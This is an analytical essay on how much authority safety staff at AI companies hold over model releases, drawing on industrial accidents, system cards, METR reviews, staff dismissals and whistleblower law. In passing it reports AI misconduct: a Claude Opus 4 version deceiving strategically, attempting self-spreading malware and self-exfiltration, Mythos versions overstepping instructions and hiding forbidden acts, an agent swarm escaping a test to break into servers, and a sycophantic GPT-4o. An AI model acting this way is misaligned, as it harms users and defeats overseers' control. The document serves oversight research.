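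In its Texas City report, the Chemical Safety Board criticises BP for reorganising the refinery without formally checking whether this made it more dangerous, and argues that such checks would have made the disaster less likely. The report also cites a 2002 survey in which only 44% of chemical companies included organisational changes in their safety reviews. Most companies therefore had the same gap, yet very few had a disaster like Texas City. The refinery's written policy did cover such changes, so it would have ranked among the better sites in a survey of written policies.

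Hindsight also makes earlier warnings seem to point straight at an explosion, although people at the time saw them among many others. In 2001, managers at Texas City predicted that a worker would die within three or four years unless safety improved. But they blamed 90% of injuries on unsafe acts and wanted workers to take more part in a programme on safe behaviour, which would have done little about an overfilled tower. The 2002 study proposed spending $235 million, mostly on storage tanks, docks and utilities, with no specific sum for the processing unit where the explosion happened. Auditors in 2001 and 2004 found problems across the refinery but mentioned none in that unit specifically.

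Before the Columbia accident, foam had come off the fuel tank on more than 80% of the shuttle flights for which NASA had usable pictures, and all of those shuttles had landed safely. An engineer who had objected each time would have been wrong dozens of times.

Some warnings are recognisable without hindsight. In the five years before the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, operators had filled the tower beyond the range of its level gauge in more than three quarters of its startups. The vent system had been involved in eight earlier incidents, and BP investigated only two of them as safety incidents. These warnings concerned the equipment that failed. People could have noticed them without predicting a disaster, but somebody had to have the responsibility and the time to collect them.

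### Comparisons that include successes

The Baker Panel came closer to a fair comparison than most investigators because it studied all five of BP's American refineries, including those that had not exploded. The table shows survey answers that the five refineries' full-time health, safety, security and environmental staff gave the panel after the accident.

| Refinery | Felt unable to challenge refinery managers on process safety without fear | Thought process safety programmes lacked adequate funding |
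|---|---|---|
| Cherry Point | 0% | 12% |
| Carson | 5% | 19% |
| Whiting | 15% | 44% |
| Texas City | 24% | 49% |
| Toledo | 28% | 63% |

All five refineries belonged to the same decentralised company, so its structure can't explain the differences between them. The panel attributed Cherry Point's good results to its small size, its stable and well-educated workforce, and managers who lived in the same remote community as their staff. Carson's results had been poor in the 1990s. Many people there credited its later improvement to a plant manager, Mike Hoffman, who had obtained money for repairs and told workers they could report problems without fear. Regulators also visited Carson almost daily.

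This weakens but doesn't refute the claim that decentralisation causes disasters. A decentralised company depends heavily on its site managers, so its sites may range from very safe to dangerous. A central safety function might help the worst sites most and even do some harm at the best. Cherry Point's staff feared that instructions from head office would damage what they had built, though the panel thought the staff were overconfident. The numbers are also small, with fewer than 25 safety staff responding at Toledo, and people at Texas City responded after a disaster that had changed how they saw their managers.

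Hoffman's later career suggests that a good manager has less effect from a distance. By 2005 he was in charge of all of BP's refining, and Texas City's managers had briefed him on the site five weeks before the explosion.

The Columbia investigators also looked at successful organisations, including the US Navy's nuclear reactor programme, where a central engineering authority controls technical standards. The programme's ships had travelled more than 128 million miles by the time the Baker Panel reported, and the panel, which included the programme's former director, called its safety record exemplary. But choosing an organisation because it succeeded has the same flaw as choosing one because it failed. Unlike a company, the Navy also doesn't have to sell anything, and its reactors have a narrower range of uses than a general-purpose AI model.

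Comparing one organisation before and after a reform also gives little evidence of whether the reform worked, because disasters are rare. NASA lost two shuttles in 113 flights and then flew 22 more without a loss. If the new technical authority had made no difference and the old rate of loss had continued, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would still have been about 68%.

These reports are therefore more reliable about how a safety function failed than about how much a stronger one would have helped. Investigators could document that the shuttle programme paid for its own safety staff and explain how this kept them quiet, but they couldn't test whether funding from headquarters would have changed the mission's outcome.

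Studying near misses would provide more cases, including ones that ended well. *Safety culture or safety behavior?* discusses a paper in which Hopkins uses air traffic control as an example. Controllers must keep aircraft two miles apart, and if two come within a mile and a half of each other, the authorities routinely investigate, even though nothing has crashed.

An AI company could treat a model that reaches outside systems during a test in the same way. For each incident, investigators would record who noticed first, whom they told, how long the warning took to reach someone who could stop the work, and whether that person stopped it. After 50 such incidents, the company would know much more about its safety staff's authority than it could learn from one disaster.

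## Release decisions at AI companies

AI companies publish some evidence about launches that safety staff delayed, restricted or improved. They often release a major model with a system card (also called a model card), which reports the tests they ran and the risks they found. OpenAI has also published a post-mortem of a launch that went wrong.

These documents are good evidence of what testers found and what the company did next, but weaker evidence of who persuaded whom, because companies tend to write "we decided" where an outside investigator would name the people who decided.

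| Decision | What safety staff or testers found | Time they had | Who decided | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Couldn't rule out that it would help people obtain weapons | Tests throughout training | Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Release with stronger safeguards |
| Release of Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | A large jump in hacking ability | Six weeks from first internal use to the announcement | Anthropic, no person named | Selected partners only, with a similar model on general release in June |
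| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off | "Significant time", in OpenAI's words | OpenAI, no person named | Launch, then withdrawal four days later |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Outside evaluators advised against any deployment | Unclear | Unclear | Anthropic changed the model and released a later version |
| Internal use of Claude Mythos Preview, February 2026 | No evidence of coherent harmful goals | 24 hours | Research leaders | Approval, followed by some serious incidents |

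Safety findings clearly changed the first two releases. In the third case, OpenAI set the testers' doubts aside. In the last two, it is hard to tell how much the advice mattered.

### Where safety findings changed the release

Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 extra safeguards because its testers were unsure whether the model needed them. The company's framework at the time required stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3, for any model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), one internal team tested several versions of the model and a second team criticised the first team's report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer received both teams' work and decided which protections the model needed.

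The testers had not established that Opus 4 was over the threshold, but under the rules of the time their uncertainty was enough to require the safeguards. NASA's managers, by contrast, had expected engineers to show that Columbia was in danger. Anthropic had anticipated the decision when it launched its previous model, so its staff had time to build the safeguards.

The safeguards had a commercial cost because the screening programs used extra computing power and sometimes blocked legitimate requests, but the launch went ahead. The case shows that safety staff could impose a moderate cost under a rule the company had already accepted. It does not show whether they could have stopped the launch if the safeguards had not been ready.

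Anthropic also interpreted its own rule. Its framework required protections that were robust to persistent attempts at misuse. In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the company acknowledged that this could mean protecting against every route to harm. It chose a looser reading, which required significant obstacles on the most likely routes, and argued that the drawbacks of stricter measures would outweigh their benefits.

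The report cited as evidence a public challenge in which people tried to get dangerous answers about chemical weapons past an earlier version of the screening programs. Of the 339 people who succeeded with the first question, only four got answers to all eight, and they needed about 50 hours each on average. However, Anthropic used smaller programs in the product, wanted them to block fewer legitimate requests, and acknowledged that they might be easier to get past. Safety staff can persuade a company that a model needs safeguards and still get less strict ones than they wanted.

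The decision was also provisional, since Anthropic could remove or adjust the protections if later tests put Opus 4 below the threshold. This confused at least one reader of the forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, who asked how a model that had reached the level differed from one the company treated as if it had.

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general sale. Its testers had found that the model could discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company withheld the model largely because of these abilities. It offered access to organisations that maintain important software, and only for defending computer systems.

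No rule required this restriction, and Anthropic stated in a footnote that it did not stem from the Responsible Scaling Policy. That policy gave the Responsible Scaling Officer the final word on how the new model changed the company's risk assessment, which concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. The restriction therefore didn't depend on the officer's formal authority.

It is unclear whether evaluators pressed for the restriction or executives reached the same view themselves after seeing the results. A list of working attacks on popular browsers is hard information in Aghion and Tirole's sense, since anyone with the right skills can check it. Evidence that strong may persuade an executive even if the person presenting it has no vote in the decision.

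The restriction kept Anthropic from selling the model generally for a limited time. On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, the company launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. According to its launch announcement, safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* confirms that the company developed the Fable models to release these capabilities more broadly. In effect, Anthropic delayed general release until it had safeguards. Ruth wanted to do the same in the earlier example, though her delay was only three weeks.

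Caution also had some commercial benefits. A wave of cyberattacks using Mythos Preview would have damaged Anthropic, and calling a product too powerful to sell also advertises it. Some outside experts were not convinced that the danger was as great as it sounded. That June, the research group Epoch AI concluded in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* that the model's ability to exploit flaws had jumped, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

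Mythos Preview is better evidence than Opus 4 that safety concerns can override commercial interest, because Anthropic gave up more and no rule required it to. But the Opus 4 case is better evidence of safety staff's own authority, because their doubts triggered the rule and the documents record which teams raised them.

### Where the company set doubts aside

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update that made GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

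OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what probably went wrong. For this update, the company added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the scores it used in reinforcement learning. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that adding the ratings, together with other changes, weakened the main score, which had kept sycophancy in check.

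Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But some of the experts who had spent time talking to the model thought its behaviour felt slightly off. None explicitly raised sycophancy, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style. OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy.

OpenAI considered withholding the update because of the testers' impressions, but launched it because users had responded well. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was misbehaving. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night, began restoring the previous version on Monday, and later said that the launch had been "the wrong call".

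The testers' unease was subjective, and OpenAI gave more weight to figures that looked much more reliable. But those figures were flawed too, because OpenAI had trained the model partly to win users' approval and then measured that approval to decide whether to launch it. A sycophantic model could therefore do well in both training and the launch evaluation.

The testers' warning looks clearer in hindsight than it was at the time. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year but has not disclosed how often testers felt uneasy about an update that turned out to be fine. If that happened most of the time, an executive had some reason to discount their unease. The testers were experienced model designers, so many of them may not have been safety staff in the sense used here.

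OpenAI already let some safety tests block a launch, but these mostly concerned harm by malicious users. It used its tests for problems such as false statements and deception more to track progress than to block launches. An evaluator with a bad result on weapons could therefore cite an established reason to stop a launch, while a tester who disliked the model's personality had to persuade the company that this was a reason to stop.

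After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the user trials looked good. This gives qualitative evidence more weight, but it doesn't give testers a vote on whether to launch. The best evidence that the promise works would be a later update that OpenAI held back because its testers were uneasy.

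### Advice against deploying Opus 4

The plainest written advice against deployment in these cases came from Apollo Research, an outside firm that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Anthropic had hired it to examine an early version of Claude Opus 4. Apollo found that this version engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. In some tests, the model tried to write self-spreading malware or left hidden notes for future copies of itself.

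Apollo didn't think the model was capable enough to cause a catastrophe this way, but it advised against deploying that version inside or outside Anthropic. The company published the advice in its system card, and Fortune (2025) reported it.

Anthropic then released a later version, so it didn't simply override Apollo. But Apollo's advice may not be why Anthropic released that version instead of the early one. Anthropic had already seen much the same behaviour in its own tests and thought that most of it came from the early version's readiness to obey harmful instructions, which it later reduced. In many of its tests, Apollo had told the model to pursue a goal at any cost.

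Anthropic didn't have results from Apollo's tests on the final model and relied on its own tests of similar situations, which suggested that the model now behaved roughly like other models on the market. Apollo could give its opinion and have it published, but it didn't get to confirm that Anthropic had fixed the problem. If Anthropic had needed Apollo's sign-off, Apollo could have insisted on testing the final version.

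Another known problem was still largely present at launch. If the final model believed that it had already begun copying itself out of Anthropic's control, it would generally continue. The company had added training against this only very late, and judged that its security would prevent any real attempt. Its alignment researchers may have agreed, or they may have argued for a delay and lost.

### Twenty-four hours to test Mythos Preview

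Anthropic used to let its employees use a new model as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. It was worried enough about Mythos Preview to limit access to a small group of testers for 24 hours. During that time, it also blocked the model from internal tools in which the model could act on its own, for example by writing and running code.

Staff from alignment, security and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) ran about a dozen quick assessments. They checked, for example, whether the model would try to steal its own weights and how it handled a week of real requests from Anthropic's programmers. They recommended going ahead, and research leaders lifted the block on 24 February 2026.

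This arrangement gave safety staff a say in internal use and kept the model blocked by default until someone approved it. But their advice matched what the company wanted, because employees were keen to use the model and it proved very useful to them. The episode therefore provides little evidence about what would have happened if the safety staff had advised against internal use.

The testers also missed the worst problems. Over the following weeks, Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions of the model. When a researcher asked one version to stop a single test job, it shut down similar jobs belonging to every user, despite warnings to be careful. In another case, a version posted an employee's technical material on a public website against the employee's wishes. The company wrote that when it first deployed these versions, it had not known how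 much risk they posed.

Some of this behaviour was too rare to find in a day. In fewer than 0.001% of interactions, early versions did something they seemed to recognise as forbidden and then tried to hide it. At a rate of one in 100,000, testers who examined 10,000 sessions would have had about a 10% chance of seeing it at least once. They would have needed roughly 300,000 sessions for a 95% chance.

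Anthropic identified other limits in its own review of the exercise. The automated testing program was poor at imitating very long working sessions, where much of the trouble later appeared. Restricting access to a few people made the test safer but less varied than real use. The deadline encouraged testers to look for the most blatant failures. Anthropic still thought the exercise worthwhile and planned to repeat it, with practice runs on earlier versions.

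In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of the original GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet a launch date its leaders had chosen. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

In both cases, limited time restricted what the safety staff could learn and therefore what they could object to. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an expert can have real authority only if she learns the facts. A company can therefore weaken its safety staff without overruling them by giving them a week for tests that need a month.

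### Google, Meta, xAI and the pauses of 2026

Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published a model card for it about three weeks later. Fortune noted in May that Google and OpenAI had both been criticized for delayed or missing cards. xAI launched Grok 4 without a card that July and published one the next month. The late cards don't show whether safety staff at Google or xAI had finished their tests and supported the launch, or had asked for more time and been overruled.

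When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it let people download the model's weights. OpenAI could withdraw its GPT-4o update within days, but Meta could not recall copies people had already downloaded. Safety staff at a company that publishes weights therefore have to settle any disagreement about a release in their favor before the launch.

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run after an incident in testing, and Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. Both pauses were costly, so they are evidence that safety concerns can prevail over commercial ones, but they are weaker evidence that safety staff have authority. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, might have announced its pause because his safety staff asked for it, or he might have made the decision himself and told them afterwards. The incident that triggered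 OpenAI's pause would probably have alarmed executives whatever the safety staff advised.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk assessment

Outside reviewers can check whether an internal judgement about a model was sound, even if they can't tell who made the judgement. The most detailed public checks come from METR, which reviewed two of Anthropic's Risk Reports in 2026.

The first was the February report. METR (2026) found that the part about models automating AI research did not adequately support the conclusion that catastrophic risk was low. Anthropic then planned changes to the public version, and METR updated its review to account for them. METR's criticism improved the company's argument, but it came after Anthropic had relied on that argument.

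The next report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), appeared in August. In one part, Anthropic argued that there was little danger of a catastrophe caused by a misaligned model, meaning one that acts against its developers' intentions. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment of that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

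Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do catastrophic damage. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or to the training meant to make the models behave well. That conclusion may stop being true as soon as the company builds a stronger model. It might have lasted longer if it had been based mainly on the safeguards.

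Jurkovic and colleagues were much more critical of the reasoning in the report, calling it "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one.

This second criticism matters a great deal for anyone relying on the assessment. Suppose a board member thinks there is an 80% chance that the risk is low, and that a sound assessment would always report a low risk correctly. If the assessment would also report "low" in seven out of ten cases where the risk was high, reading it should raise her confidence only to about 85%. If it would make that mistake in just one case out of ten, her confidence should rise to about 98%. (These figures are invented.)

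METR also concluded that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. It based this on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of the report.

The October review was fairly brief, and METR had seen only the internal version of the Risk Report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove any part of the review, but it removed nothing. METR made small changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but kept all its conclusions.

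METR had much better access for its next review, including a private version of the August report and a large amount of other unpublished data. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again accepted that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

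In April, Anthropic's staff judged that Mythos Preview was below the threshold, which they defined as compressing two years of progress into one, but they were less confident than they had been for any earlier model. Mythos Preview had improved faster than the previous trend, though they attributed the extra improvement to causes other than AI speeding up the research. They also wrote that the model was too capable for many of their most objective tests, so they relied increasingly on trends and employees' opinions.

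The August report also updated the threshold for automated research. A company that both sets a threshold and decides whether a model has crossed it has a lot of discretion. An outside reviewer can use the evidence to challenge the company's decision about whether a model crossed the threshold, but has less basis for challenging where the company set it.

More access didn't make it easier for METR to show the public its reasons. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, but Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, but the removals leave outsiders to take METR's word for much of the assessment. METR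 added that much of the removed evidence was open to several interpretations.

METR's reviews of the August report also came late. The first appeared more than three months after the July date that both documents described. A reviewer who found a serious danger by then might have influenced the next model, but employees and perhaps customers would already have been using the old one.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that a team of six from METR would get almost the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk assessors, along with company computers and office space. According to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic cannot veto the publication of the team's risk analysis. With this access, the team could notice a problem before a launch and raise it with the people who decide, but they could still reject its advice.

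## Dismissals, resignations and protection for those who object

A company that overrules one of its safety researchers can usually also dismiss her, whereas an outside evaluator whose advice it rejects still has her own employer. In California, where several of the leading AI companies are based, employers can generally dismiss someone without a reason, or for any reason the law doesn't forbid.

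This threat can weaken a researcher's authority even if nobody carries it out. The hypothetical researcher will receive her $2 million in shares only if she stays. Suppose she thinks an objection carries a 2% risk of dismissal, which gives it an expected cost of $40,000. If she then sees colleagues lose their jobs and raises her estimate to 10%, the expected cost rises to $200,000. Her rights haven't changed, but she will probably object only to the launches she is surest are unsafe, and an executive may mistake her silence about the others for agreement.

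### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI let the research groups METR and Redwood Research examine its internal records of the attack. On 1 October, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation of the attack, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

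A week later, the three published a letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that they had acted "within the working norms of the time" and that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak. The table combines the letter with what each of them posted online.

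| Researcher | Work at OpenAI | Reason the researcher reports | Researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Technical contact for METR's inquiry | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still writing the policies |
| Balesni | Alignment tests, and an effort to get companies to keep AI reasoning readable | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He removed sensitive details first and checked with his managers |
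| Wang | Co-led work on safety cases | Opening an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and she reported the mistake within minutes |

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. The article also includes an internal memo in which a research leader "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations and denied that OpenAI dismisses people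 for raising concerns.

Nobody disputes that OpenAI dismissed the three, that Korbak's job included dealing with METR, or that Wang opened an email meant for an executive. Neither side has said the quarrel was about a launch, so the case is evidence about how secure safety staff are in their jobs, but only indirect evidence about their say over releases.

Outsiders can't judge whether the three broke the rules, because OpenAI has not published the details. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. The three deny leaking to the press, and Balesni says he never shared the company's intellectual property. METR declined to comment.

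Both accounts could be partly true, since OpenAI refers to its policies and the researchers refer to working norms. If staff routinely shared more with outside groups than the written policy allowed, the three could have broken the policy while doing what their colleagues did. Meyer and Rowan would call this gap between policy and practice decoupling. It lets managers enforce a neglected rule against whomever they choose. The best test would be whether colleagues who shared similar material kept their jobs, but only OpenAI has the records to answer that.

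The dismissals could frighten colleagues even if OpenAI was right. A researcher who knew which rule the three had broken could follow it and feel as safe as before, but Korbak says that OpenAI told him its reason only verbally and gave no details of what he had said or when. OpenAI may have good grounds for withholding the details, such as the employees' privacy or the risk of a lawsuit, but its remaining staff then have to guess what is forbidden. How many of them are afraid is unknown. The letter comes from three people with a grievance, and frightened employees are unlikely to come forward to confirm it.

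Korbak also says that he learned of his dismissal in a meeting with OpenAI's head of safety, after which a security guard took his badge and walked him out. Hopkins wants safety specialists to answer to more senior safety specialists, but if Korbak's account is right, having a senior safety leader above him did not protect him.

The letter's recipients could do little for its authors. OpenAI's leaders appoint the members of the Safety Advisory Group, and the board committee's published powers cover safeguards and releases but not dismissals.

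OpenAI had faced a similar dispute in April 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its Superalignment team, over an alleged leak. He later said the leak was a document about safety preparations that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment, after removing what he thought was sensitive. He had also sent the board a memo criticising the company's security. OpenAI said his security concerns had not led to his dismissal.

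Critics stressed the date of the 2026 dismissals. In the opinion piece *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch and two co-writers (2026) point out that the dismissals came two days after OpenAI's president signed the White House Accord, which commits companies to working with an outside auditor or evaluator. The timing looks bad, but it may be a coincidence if OpenAI was already investigating the three. The writers also help AI whistleblowers for a living, so they aren't neutral.

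### What outside evaluators got

The people who wrote the letter feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to give outside evaluators less access. On 12 September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised these evaluators "employee-like access". The company did not abandon the idea, and in November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. But Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

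These agreements affect OpenAI's own staff, because an employee could tell an evaluator about a danger. OpenAI approves in advance which employees may speak freely with Apollo. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may tell readers so.

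Suppose Ruth, the head of safety whose company launched a model over her objection, worked under these terms. If she were on the approved list, she could tell Apollo what had happened, but Apollo would need the company's confirmation or other evidence before publishing it. If she were not on the list, the company would learn early in the conversation that she had approached Apollo, which would probably deter an employee who fears dismissal.

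Transluce's terms offer a better route to OpenAI's board. Transluce can take disputes to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive its full, unredacted findings. The committee could therefore learn of a danger that OpenAI's managers had played down, but only if it fell within the six-week study of OpenAI's alignment tests.

OpenAI told critics that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Early signs are mixed. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the four-month project.

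### Researchers who resigned

A researcher who loses an argument can also resign. The best-known case is Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team. OpenAI set up the team in 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Leike resigned in May 2024, writing that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders for some time about the company's core priorities, that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

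Leike complained partly about resources, which executives can withhold to limit a team's influence without overruling it. OpenAI dissolved the team the month he resigned, so his resignation didn't get it more computing power. Leike moved to Anthropic, where he still worked in July 2026.

Two departures in February 2026 also concerned commercial pressure. Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, wrote on leaving that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was for him and the organisation to act on their values, but he did not name a specific launch or decision. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned over the company's plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT, which went ahead.

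Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic that September had the largest public effect. His letter, which warned that AI could escape human control, drew more than 100 million views within days and led three senators with different views on AI to support the same legislation, according to *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (The News International, 2026). *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that he was also due to testify to New York's city council.

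Coxon had spent three years on pre-training, so he was a model-builder, not a member of the safety staff. His case shows that an insider can gain a great deal of political influence by leaving, but not that safety staff can get the same attention or that threatening to leave would have changed a release while he was still employed.

Public resignations are also a poor guide to what the remaining researchers think. Suppose 90 of a company's 100 safety researchers think their advice is taken seriously and 10 do not. If three from each group leave and only the dissatisfied ones publish letters, every public account will be a complaint, even though 90% of the researchers were satisfied. Resignations can also understate dissatisfaction, since some dissatisfied researchers stay to keep their shares or visas, or because they think their replacements would be worse.

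Resignations may also reduce the number of people left to object. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the people who care most about an organisation's quality, and are most likely to press for improvement, are often the first to leave. If that happened at an AI company, each principled resignation would slightly weaken internal opposition to the next launch.

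### Acting together

Dismissing one objector is much easier than dismissing hundreds. In July 2026, shortly after the Hugging Face attack, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing the automation of AI research, since no company or country would want to slow down alone. According to Korbak and colleagues, 1,171 people signed it, 394 of whom worked at OpenAI.

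The signatories took less risk than a reader might infer from the numbers, because many of their bosses signed too, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer. Both companies publicly backed the petition, while Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published his opposition to that kind of thinking the same day, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026). Meta's own chief scientist had signed. The signatories also addressed their request to the government and didn't ask any employer to delay a model or give its safety staff a vote.

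Pressure for a slowdown grew in the following weeks. Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) reported that lawmakers called for new rules after Coxon's warning. Two days later, in PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026), Amodei argued that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical capability levels could greatly reduce the danger. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November. The petition may have contributed, but it is very unlikely to have changed Amodei's mind, since he had signed it himself. The attack on Hugging Face could explain both the petition and the pause.

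When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, the company's staff showed how much power employees at AI companies can have. More than 700 of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and he was back within five days. The board had the formal authority to remove him, but could not keep him out when nearly the whole staff objected.

But that revolt supported a chief executive, and it came when many employees were about to sell shares at a high price. Colleagues who joined a protest against a profitable launch would be acting against their financial interest. Safety staff are also a small part of each company, so they would need many product engineers to join them. Korbak, Wang and Balesni end their letter with a version of that revolt's slogan, "OpenAI is nothing without its people", but no comparable revolt followed their own dismissal.

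### What California law protects

California's SB 53 has its own protections for employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which should include most safety staff. A developer may not punish them for reporting either of two things:

- that the developer has broken the Act
- that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk, meaning roughly one incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage

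The employee must have reasonable grounds for her belief and report it to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above her, or a colleague with the power to investigate. If she later sues and shows that her report probably contributed to her dismissal, the company must provide clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. This high standard helps protect her from dismissal on a pretext. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

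In Ruth's test, the model broke into 9 practice networks, above her company's threshold of 5. If she wrote to the chief executive that launching without the extra safeguards would break the company's published framework, the law would probably protect her. If the model had broken into only 4 networks, she would need reasonable grounds for thinking that it posed a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to get the same protection. Her unease about the jump from 2 to 4 might not be enough. In either case, the chief executive could still launch the model.

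The law probably would not protect an employee who took the same concern to METR. Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who knows of no law that protects disclosures to outside safety organisations and thinks there probably shouldn't be one. AI companies have secrets, some of which would be dangerous in the wrong hands, and a legal right to share them with any private group would be hard to limit. Still, companies now rely on such groups to check their work, so an employee may have the least legal protection when she talks to the people best able to judge her concern.

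Bullock did not know what the three OpenAI researchers had shared and did not judge whether OpenAI was right to dismiss them. They might have a stronger claim if they had also raised dangers with their managers and could show that this contributed to their dismissal. SB 53 took effect only in January 2026, so it is too early to tell how courts will treat such a claim.

### Company channels and exit agreements

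A company's own promises can go further than the law, but the company also interprets them. Anthropic has promised to protect staff who report breaches of its safety policy. In 2024 it also promised not to use non-disparagement terms, which bar people from criticising the company, in ways that would discourage them from raising safety concerns publicly.

The undertaking followed a scandal at OpenAI. In May 2024, Vox revealed that departing employees risked losing shares they had already earned unless they signed an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance there, refused to sign, believing he was giving up about 85% of his family's wealth. Altman said he was embarrassed, that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares, and that it would drop the terms. It later released former employees from them.

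The terms may have distorted the public record for years, because anyone who signed could not explain why she had left or reveal that the terms kept her from explaining. They also weakened the threat of resignation, since an executive has less to fear from a researcher who will leave quietly.

### Protection in the nuclear industry

The American nuclear industry has had stronger rules for decades. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear plants, forbids plant operators and their contractors from punishing workers who raise safety concerns with the NRC or their employer. It can fine an operator or act against its licence. Under a separate law, a worker who thinks her employer has punished her for raising concerns can complain to the Department of Labor within 180 days and may win back her job and lost pay. In 2005, Congress gave workers the right to go to federal court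 if the department takes longer than a year.

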